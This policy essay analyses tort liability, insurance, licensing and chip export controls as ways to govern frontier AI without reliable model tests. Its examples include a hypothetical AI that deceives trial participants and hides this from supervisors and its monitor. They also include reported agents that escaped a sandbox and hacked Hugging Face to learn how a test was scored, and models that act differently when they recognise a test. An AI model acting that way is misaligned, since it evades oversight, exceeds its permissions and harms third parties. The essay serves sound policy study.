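The patient would still have to prove causation. If an agent broke into the hospital's systems by itself, computer logs might be enough. Causation is much harder to prove if a criminal used a model for advice. Suppose 3 in 100 would-be attackers succeed without the model and 5 in 100 succeed with it. Two of every five successful attacks by people who used the model would then have failed without it, so the chance that it caused any particular one is 40 per cent. Civil courts normally require more than 50 per cent, so every victim could lose even though the model increased the number of successful attacks by two-thirds. Finding the real success rates would also require reliable model evaluations.

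Foreseeability matters too, because strict liability normally covers only the kind of harm that made the activity dangerous. A tiger's owner has to pay for a bite, but probably not for the injuries of a visitor who trips over the tiger while it sleeps. Courts would have to decide which harms from a frontier model fall within this rule, and whether a user's deliberate crime relieves the developer of responsibility. They would also have to put a price on the damage. This is routine for a broken leg, but if false stories distort an election, there may be no individual with a loss that a court can compensate.

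Even so, strict liability has a large advantage when safety science is immature. Under negligence, a company that follows established practice has little legal reason to look for anything better. Strict liability gives it a reason, because it saves money whenever it prevents an accident, even with a safeguard that no regulator or judge has thought of.

### Weil's proposal for near misses

Strict liability still can't make a company pay more than it has. A company worth $50 billion might run a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 million. If it cared only about money, it would spend at most $5 million to eliminate the risk.

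Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters like this, where compensation would not be feasible. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* lists the three parts of his solution: strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody could insure. Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation. Weil would impose them after a near miss, an accident small enough for the company to pay for but linked to a much larger risk.

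Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its human supervisors and from the AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. The system's deployers were lucky, because it might have concealed its aims until it could do far more damage. If a jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, the expected loss is $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000.

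This charges the full expected loss to a company that has already had a near miss. Before deployment, however, the company didn't know that it would have one. If only 1 in 100 such deployments leads to a near miss, the company can expect to pay an average of $20 million for a risk worth $2 billion. For its expected payment to equal the expected loss, the court has to divide by the chance of a near miss:

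punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × size of loss) ÷ chance of a near miss

With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $100 million. If the chance of a near miss is 1 per cent, punitive damages for each near miss must be $10 billion to cover that loss. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 1 in 1,000, the damages rise to $100 billion. They are just as sensitive to the chance of a near miss.

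| Chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Award if a near miss is 10% likely | Award if it is 1% likely | Award if it is 0.1% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

Nobody can currently tell a jury which row or column is right. Even METR's reviewers, who saw confidential evidence, were unsure about the risk from Anthropic's models. Expert witnesses could honestly defend figures that differ by a factor of 100. The largest awards would also bankrupt most companies, which is the problem the formula was supposed to solve.

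Weil accepts that estimating the chance of a catastrophe is a "formidable" challenge, but argues that a jury would be in a better position than a regulator because it would have a specific failure to study. This is a real advantage, since a jury would learn much more from evidence that a system deliberately deceived its monitors, for example, than from a clean test result. But a jury can't tell from one failure whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and the award would be ten times larger in the first case.

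American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. They also dislike awards that greatly exceed the compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the malice requirement, but neither can overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution.

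A legislature could make the awards more predictable by fixing them in advance, for example at $10 billion whenever an agent deceives its supervisors and someone dies as a result. The amount would still rest on a guess about risk, but lawmakers would guess only once, and developers would know how much they would owe for a near miss.

### Should lawsuits lead or fill gaps?

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (May 2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung considered what tort law could do before and after governments regulate frontier AI. According to Weil, who replied that August, they wanted tort law to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. They doubted that it could deal with very large harms and feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. They also worried that judges would adapt the law too slowly and that reckless developers would ignore the threat of being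 sued.

Weil argues that liability should come first because it directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. A tax can address the similar problem of carbon emissions because officials can measure them. Officials can't measure how much risk an AI developer creates, but they can often trace an accident to a particular system and its owner. In response to concerns about innovation, Weil argues that strict liability would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits.

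That reply assumes that developers receive most of the benefits. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits, including $1 billion in profit for its developer, and cause $2 billion in expected harm. Releasing it would be worthwhile for society, but a developer liable for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion. Weil proposes subsidising beneficial AI directly, which would work if governments could identify it. He also agrees that courts may move too slowly, and wants legislatures to write the liability rules before the first big case.

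Weil's strongest argument is that regulators face the same lack of information. Anyone who sets a safety rule must estimate the danger, at least implicitly, before any accident has provided evidence. But regulators don't always need as precise an estimate as a jury would. While a tenfold error in Weil's formula always changes the award tenfold, it may not change a legislature's decision about a compute threshold, because the legislature only has to judge whether missed dangers are bad enough to justify the threshold.

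On balance, Weil's argument is stronger for accidents that companies can pay for, especially where nobody knows which safeguards to require, but his critics' argument is stronger for catastrophes. In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan calls for regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts able to investigate and reduce the risks. These bodies or experts could demand records immediately, but they would need the same immature tests to evaluate the models.

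### Disasters without warnings, and races

Weil admits that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would never cause the smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits. Developers who expected this could ignore punitive damages.

Liability might also encourage developers to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. For example, a company could train its agents to stop small, visible thefts without changing their underlying tendency to steal. The company would then face fewer lawsuits, but everyone else would lose a warning about the remaining danger. Courts could partly correct this by reserving the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, but they would need to understand why the model misbehaved. A company might also hide a near miss, so liability works better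 alongside laws that require companies to report incidents.

Racing between companies also weakens liability as a deterrent. If releasing a model a month early would earn a developer an extra $1 billion and add $100 million in expected lawsuit costs, the developer will release early. But if most of that $1 billion would otherwise have gone to a rival with an equally good model, society gains little from the extra risk. Larger damages awards would help, but a company that expects to be overtaken may see bankruptcy as no worse than losing the race.

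Some effects of racing also fall outside tort law. In another of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a dangerous system. No court would make Meta pay for what OpenAI's system did. A foreign developer might also ignore an American judgment. Weil suggests that countries could agree to enforce one another's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would do so. He would use other policies here, such as direct rules on publishing models and exemptions from competition law so that companies could agree to slow down.

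### Insurance and the nuclear example

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for risk before anyone was hurt. Under Weil's plan, a company could not deploy its model unless it could afford a policy or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself. Executives who underestimated the danger would have to convince an insurer with its own money at stake. But lawmakers would need model evaluations to scale the required coverage with dangerous capabilities. They could avoid this by requiring the same amount from every frontier developer, but that would treat careful and careless companies alike.

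The insurer would still have to set a price. Car insurers can use millions of past claims, but no one has made a claim for an AI catastrophe. The expected cost of a $10 billion policy is $1 million a year if the annual chance of a full payout is 1 in 10,000, and $100 million if it is 1 in 100. Insurers also rely on accidents happening separately, but a flaw in one popular model could cause thousands of losses on the same day.

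Some insurers have responded by avoiding AI. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, reportedly asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. Since January 2026, the standard policy forms used by much of the American market have included optional exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers sell special AI policies, but these usually cover tens of millions of dollars at most. They mostly concern ordinary business losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice, so it is hard to infer from them what catastrophe cover would cost. Still, given these exclusions and limits, a law requiring billions of dollars of cover could amount to a ban if no one was willing to sell it.

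Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. The official study estimated that the worst accident would cost $7 billion, but American insurers would provide only $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million from the government and capped the industry's liability for an accident at the combined $560 million, or 8 per cent of the estimated worst case. Insurers now cover each site for $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. After a serious release of radiation, companies also give up many of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

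Weil reports that van der Merwe and colleagues suggested this system as a possible model for AI, and he strongly disagrees. He points out that engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI systems. A cap would leave the public to bear the largest risks and weaken the companies' reasons to reduce them. In his view, the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

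The nuclear system shows that insurers will cover a hazard nobody can measure if the law caps how much they might have to pay. But removing the cap doesn't guarantee deterrence either. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, yet Tokyo Electric Power put off building defences after calculating in 2008 that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could strike its Fukushima plant. After the 2011 meltdowns, it couldn't pay the compensation by itself, and the government provided financing and took control of the company.

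The American rule that every reactor owner contributes after an accident at any reactor may be more useful for AI. If five frontier developers each owed $20 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them, victims could claim from a $100 billion fund. The fund would cover only a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, but each company would have a financial reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants because they understood that an accident at one could ruin them all. Lawmakers could require such contributions without estimating how dangerous any particular model was.

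### Ball's liability shield

Dean Ball proposes using protection from liability to encourage frontier AI developers to seek voluntary certification from private organisations authorised by the government. A certified developer would be protected from tort lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The government would oversee the certifiers and could withdraw the authority of any that became too lenient.

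Ball's plan could give developers clearer duties than negligence law does. A specialist organisation could revise its requirements faster than a legislature, and would probably understand them better than a jury that sees one case. Victims could no longer sue over misuse, but everyone might gain if certified companies prevented more of it.

That trade is worthwhile only if certification shows that a company actually prevents misuse. A certifier can easily check that a developer keeps records, protects its models from theft and employs a security team, but tests of whether its safeguards will stop a determined criminal barely exist. Without them, a developer could receive the shield for passing a checklist. It would then have less reason to look for better safeguards, because it would no longer have to pay damages for its customers' crimes.

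Competition between certifiers could make this worse. AI developers could choose the least demanding certifier, just as steamboat owners could seek out a lenient inspector under the 1838 law. The government's power to withdraw a certifier's authority is meant to prevent this, but without good tests, officials might not notice that a certifier's standards were too low until after a disaster.

A legislature could reduce the danger by starting with a narrow shield, such as one that covers small frauds but not mass deaths, and widening it as tests improved. Since Ball's shield concerns misuse by customers, it probably wouldn't protect a developer whose own agents attacked someone during a test.

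### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, while the company was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that agents escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. Hugging Face said that the agents reached five customer datasets while looking for answers to the test, but METR investigated and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

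On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the attack. Lotz (2026) called the case a landmark in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a system without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit also cites a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the nonprofit may struggle to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, since the company says it learned of the attack only afterwards. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

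On November 12, four other nonprofits sued five developers in a single suit. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and describes other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably but deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during experiments, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Xinhua's *California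 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The state is suing for unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, rather than for negligence. Much of its claim rests on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. OpenAI had promised close monitoring and secure test environments. A court can compare those promises with the company's records without deciding how safe a frontier model should be. But a developer that promised nothing would be harder to sue under this theory.

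The other claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. States have used it against makers of dangerous products, with mixed results. In a California case over lead paint, three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids in 2021. To win this claim, California will probably have to show that OpenAI's testing was unreasonable, which again requires a view about precautions. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, Bonta told reporters that the law simply requires "proper safeguards" for anything that could injure someone. It is hard to decide which safeguards are "proper," so the state's best evidence may be basic failures that a judge can assess without a new science of AI safety, such as a test environment that agents could escape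 and warnings that nobody acted on.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has since published technical reports on the incident and tightened its monitoring and internet restrictions. If other labs had the same problem, that could help OpenAI show that it followed common practice, although the tugboat case shows that an entire industry can be careless. The shared problem could also help the state show that the danger was foreseeable.

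California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation by each defendant, the total is $400,000. If the court instead counted a million misled users, it would be $5 billion. The break-in resembles Weil's idea of a near miss, but the penalties aren't the near-miss payment he proposed because neither total reflects the chance of an AI catastrophe. California also wants OpenAI to return money and give up profits from the alleged violations.

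A court order could matter more than the penalties. A judge could order OpenAI to keep experimental agents off the live internet and report every escape, and inspectors could check both. An order to maintain "adequate" safeguards would leave the judge to decide what adequate means. The case could also reveal information that earlier requests did not. At the end of September, California served the subpoena announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), but it complains that it received mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

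Bonta was still publicising the accusations in his newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on them by early December. Other cases may test different theories first. Florida's suit against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users includes claims for negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

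On the five-stage test, liability does well at the trigger, because a case usually starts with an injury or a misleading statement rather than a prediction. The duty to take reasonable care depends on technical tools when the precaution is a safeguard that nobody can measure, but strict liability doesn't require a court to define reasonable care. Detection relies on victims, computer logs and company documents, and it fails if nobody can trace the harm to a model. At the judgement stage, courts can decide many ordinary accidents under strict liability without a model evaluation, but Weil's punitive damages and accurate insurance premiums both require an estimate of catastrophic risk. Release is easy when a company pays and the case closes, but harder if a court order lasts until the company's safeguards are adequate, because a judge then has to decide whether they work.

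## Can governments license AI companies without reliable model tests?

A licensing agency can stop a company before it trains or sells a model, whereas people usually sue after a harm has happened. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to create such an agency for the most capable AI models. Governments can license the companies that build these models based on things like security, staffing and records, without testing the models. But officials also have to decide whether a company's precautions are good enough, which requires evaluations that nobody can yet do reliably.

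### Three powers called licensing

Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission to operate. A bank, for example, needs a charter before it can take deposits, and the office that grants the charter reviews the bank's owners, managers and finances. Under model approval, officials review each product separately, as the FDA does before a drug can be sold. Continuing supervision applies to companies already in business. Federal Reserve examiners, for example, monitor the largest American banks all year and can order changes without closing a bank.

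| Power | What officials decide | Do they need model tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Whether a company may build frontier models at all | Not if the conditions concern owners, money and security |
| Model approval | Whether a company may release a particular model | Yes |
| Continuing supervision | Whether a company still runs itself properly | Not to check what it does, but yes to decide whether that is enough |

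Governments can combine licensing with supervision. An American nuclear operator needs a licence for each reactor, and federal inspectors then work at the plant permanently. Supervision is useful because it adds milder penalties than withdrawing a licence. If hundreds of millions of people used a company's models, a regulator would hesitate to shut it down over missing records. A supervisor could instead fine the company or delay its next training run until it supplied them.

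### Why cover companies rather than models?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules for frontier AI should mainly apply to large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Lawmakers could pick another amount, or count only spending on compute. An accountant can check the total, although a company might dispute which projects belong in it.

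Supporters of a spending trigger expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their methods. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics because it reasoned before answering. Its training compute was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the bill that California's governor vetoed that month. A spending trigger would have covered OpenAI whichever method it used.

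With a company-wide rule, lawmakers also don't have to define a "new" model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that required a safety filing for each new one would have to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies could report at regular intervals on everything they are training, storing or using.

An agency that approves models one at a time could miss dangers that extend beyond any single model. A spy could steal a new training method, or a badly vetted employee could sabotage a safety system. A developer might also have a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. The agency could approve both, even though they would be dangerous together.

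Lawmakers could try to make dangerous behaviour itself the trigger for licensing. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would discourage developers from looking for such behaviour, while the public still depends on them to find it.

AI companies have been compared to banks rather than drug makers. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after shipping it, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. The safety of an AI service similarly depends on the developer continuing to monitor it and protect it against attacks. The comparison works well for models that run on the developer's own computers, but less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer has little control over those after release.

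None of this shows that companies should need a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan think some disclosure is warranted, but they list other duties only as possibilities. A developer might have to write procedures for managing risks, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors for its riskiest decisions. The strictest rules would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences, constant inspections and security clearances for staff.

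### What inspectors can check

Inspectors can check a good deal about an AI company without testing its models, but each check leaves a question that does require testing.

| Subject | What an inspector can check | What still requires knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Who can copy the model, and whether hired hackers can steal it | How much protection the model needs |
| Governance | Whether a risk officer has the power to delay a release | Whether the officer should have delayed it |
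| Finances | Whether the company has enough capital or insurance for a given loss | How large the loss could be |
| Responsible officers | Who signed the safety plan | Whether the plan was good enough to sign |
| Records | Whether the company keeps logs of its training, tests and agents | Whether the logs would reveal a dangerous tendency |
| Own commitments | Whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results | Whether those were the right tests |

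Security is probably the best basis for a licence. Specialists already test banks and power companies by trying to break in, and they could do the same at an AI company without knowing what its models can do. Containing a model is harder than keeping thieves out, however, because it depends on how good the model is at escaping, as OpenAI learned from the attack on Hugging Face.

Naming a responsible officer can also change how a company behaves. Since 2016, British regulators have approved senior bank managers individually, and they can fine a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. An AI executive who faced a personal fine would have good reason to ask whether every agent was being monitored and to keep a written record of the answer.

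These conditions would catch carelessness and exclude companies that can't protect a model from theft or say who is in charge of it. But a well-run company could pass every check in the middle column and still build a dangerous model.

### Compliance and adequacy in ARI's blueprint

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law. It separates whether a company follows its safety plan from whether the plan is any good. ARI proposes supervision rather than licensing in the strict sense, since a developer wouldn't need permission to start operating. Its rules would also replace the federal government's current practice of holding back models under unpublished criteria.

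The blueprint covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to name a responsible officer and publish a safety framework that covers weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that escape control.

Suppose two companies promise to add stronger filters if a model helps novices complete more than 20 per cent of a difficult laboratory task. Company A adds the filters because its model scores 24 per cent, and Company B does nothing because its model scores 12 per cent. An examiner can confirm from their records that both have kept their promises, a check that ARI calls compliance assurance.

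Adequacy assurance means checking whether the frameworks meet federal minimum standards. Someone has to decide whether 20 per cent is the right limit, whether Company A's filters would stop a determined person, and whether Company B's model would have scored 30 per cent with more skilled testers. ARI would eventually let accredited private organisations check compliance, but only the government could ever judge adequacy, and officials would still have to do so with today's tests.

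ARI proposes that one federal team test models and another, modelled on the Federal Reserve's bank supervisors, examine each company's practices. The testers could find that a model had crossed a limit and the company had not responded, and the examiners could find that the company had never run a test. But if the tests missed a capability, neither team would be likely to notice.

The regulator would update the standards periodically and could never reduce the public's margin of safety. This would stop companies from weakening their promises when a rival caught up. But if a developer wanted to replace one safeguard with another, officials would have to measure both to confirm that the margin hadn't shrunk. ARI also wants the regulator to eventually replace the compute threshold with a definition based on capabilities, so the trigger for regulation would depend on model tests too.

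Other parts of the blueprint require only counting. Developers would report every quarter how much of their compute goes to autonomous research by AI systems, and what share of the results people review. An auditor can verify, for example, that people review 5 per cent of the results, but whether that is enough depends on what the systems might do in the unreviewed work.

### Making developers prove their case

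ARI would halt further development or deployment while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. With poor tests, the dispute could last a long time, and the developer would bear the cost of the delay. A licensing law could go further and require every developer to justify its safety evidence before getting a licence.

Drug regulation shows how well this can work. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA, refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was too weak. She didn't know that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the law didn't require her to. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies around the world, but very few in the United States.

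In 2024 Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart proposed something similar for AI in *Declare and Justify*. They pointed out that a reassuring test result rests on the assumptions that the developer has thought of the important ways the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real danger, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Developers would have to state and defend these assumptions, and development would stop if they couldn't justify them or if the tests showed unacceptable danger. A weak test would then count against a licence, whereas under many current rules it helps the company pass.

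Some of the evidence would be easy to produce. Suppose a licence requires 95 per cent confidence that an agent causes a serious accident less than once in a million tasks. A company could meet this requirement by running about three million automated test tasks without an accident. But the calculation is valid only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the agent behaves the same way in both. A developer would struggle to defend the second assumption, because models such as Claude Fable 5.2 can behave differently when they recognise a test.

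Barnett and Thiergart concede that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions well. If a regulator applied their rule strictly today, probably no frontier developer would get a licence, so the licensing law would amount to a ban. Some people want that, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both authors worked. But a legislature that wants a ban should vote for one. Congress quickly suspended the saccharin ban, and it would face much more pressure to suspend a licensing law that unexpectedly stopped all frontier AI.

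Drug approval avoids this problem because companies can meet the burden. Most drugs fail in human trials, but researchers know how to run a trial that a good drug will pass. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found that the same approach fits AI poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define, nobody knows the range of possible harms, and the risks can spread to people who never used it.

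A regulator could license AI companies without requiring proof of safety. It might license any developer whose evidence was as good as current methods allow, which would reward careful companies but also let through dangers that the methods can't detect. It could also license a model in stages, much as drug companies test on dozens of people before thousands. A developer might first get permission to use a model internally with no internet access, then to offer it to 1,000 vetted customers, and then to sell it to everyone. Each stage would supply better evidence for the next, but the early stages would only catch faults that show up on a small scale.

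### The bills in Congress

The United States has no federal licensing law for frontier AI. The most detailed bill is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on July 23. It would license the organisations that check AI developers, but the developers would only have to register.

The bill sorts companies by their revenue and AI spending over three years. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million. To build or run a frontier model, it must file a statement of its owners, offices and contacts and pay a fee, but no official has to approve the statement. An outside auditor must also check every year whether the company follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, which has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion,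 must also hire a licensed verifier to assess at least every six months whether its precautions are adequate, a judgement that ARI would never let the government delegate.

Precautions are adequate under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. A verifier could probably defend putting the chance of catastrophe at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The expected loss is $10 billion at the lower estimate, so the model passes, but $100 billion at the higher one, so it fails.

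The burden of proof in this bill could also prevent assessments from ever starting. Before licensing a verifier, the Commerce Department must find that every element of the verifier's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable protection against catastrophe. Developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licenses the first one, so if no applicant can meet the burden, developers can carry on as before. If the bill placed an impossible burden on developers instead, AI development would stop.

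ARI objects that the bill leaves developers to decide whether releasing a high-risk model is worth it. The commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency, but according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. A developer whose tests were inconclusive could therefore usually go ahead. The bill would also override the state disclosure laws.

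In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that it would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that companies were taking reasonable steps. The government could also block the release of certain models, and companies could challenge this in federal court. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published the bill's text. Without the text, it is impossible to tell who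 would win in court if the tests were inconclusive.

The talks had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In December, AI bills were still in committee, and members were already discussing what the next Congress would do, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). That Congress convenes in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

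### Incumbents, capture and evasion

Licences can protect the companies that already have them. If examinations and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they take 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget but 40 per cent of a $50 million one. A high size threshold exempts the smaller company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count as one of the threshold's main advantages. But it doesn't help a well-funded newcomer that has to wait for permission while its licensed rivals keep selling. The agency could promise a decision within, say, 90 days, but it would have to guess if the tests were still inconclusive by then.

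Large companies may also gain too much influence over the regulator, a problem economists call capture. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so the agency would have to recruit from those companies and would often lose staff to them. ARI proposes to rotate examiners and restrict their moves into industry. Private verifiers would receive their fees through a fund run by the regulator, which would also limit the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer.

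These are sensible protections, but independent supervisors can also fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had found many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time. AI supervisors could delay even more easily, because they could always say the evidence was uncertain. The threat of lawsuits might keep private verifiers careful, and ARI opposes shielding them from suits once the public depends on their work. The FRONTIER Act would instead make licensed verifiers immune from suits over catastrophes unless a victim proved wilful misconduct.

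A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year might try to avoid a size trigger by dividing its work among three subsidiaries that spend $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry with so few companies. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer's affiliates together. Independent companies that shared a project would be harder to treat as one, because no single owner would control them.

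The most serious problem for company-based rules is that small developers catch up. If the cost of building a dangerous ability falls by two-thirds a year, an ability that costs $1 billion today will cost about $37 million in three years. Many companies could then build it without coming near the threshold that triggers the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer". They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Supervising the largest developers would still give governments early warning, since those companies would usually reach a dangerous ability first. However, the rules would have to change as the ability spread, and the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

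On the five-stage test, company licensing needs no model evaluation at the trigger stage if the trigger is based on spending or compute. Duties covering security, records and named officers don't depend on technical tools, but a duty to take adequate precautions does. At the detection stage, inspectors can find missing logs more easily than an ineffective safeguard. At the judgement stage, officials can decide from documents whether a company kept its promises. If they have to decide whether its models are safe enough, poor tests will often mean that the side with the burden of proof loses. At the release stage, a company that lost its licence over bad security can get it back by fixing the problem, but one that has to prove its model safe may have to wait until the science of evaluation improves.

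## Do chip export controls avoid the need to measure model risk?

The US government restricts sales of AI chips to China without testing any AI models. Officials look at how fast a chip is, how large it is and where the buyer has its headquarters. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, so companies that can't get them should struggle to build one. The controls don't require model evaluations, but they only work if officials know where the chips go and who uses them, and officials often lack that information.

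### How officials rate a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying speed by bit length makes the results comparable. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both speeds give a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's data sheet lists speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the rules don't count those.

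A buyer could get around a limit on TPP by wiring together many small chips. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
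|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

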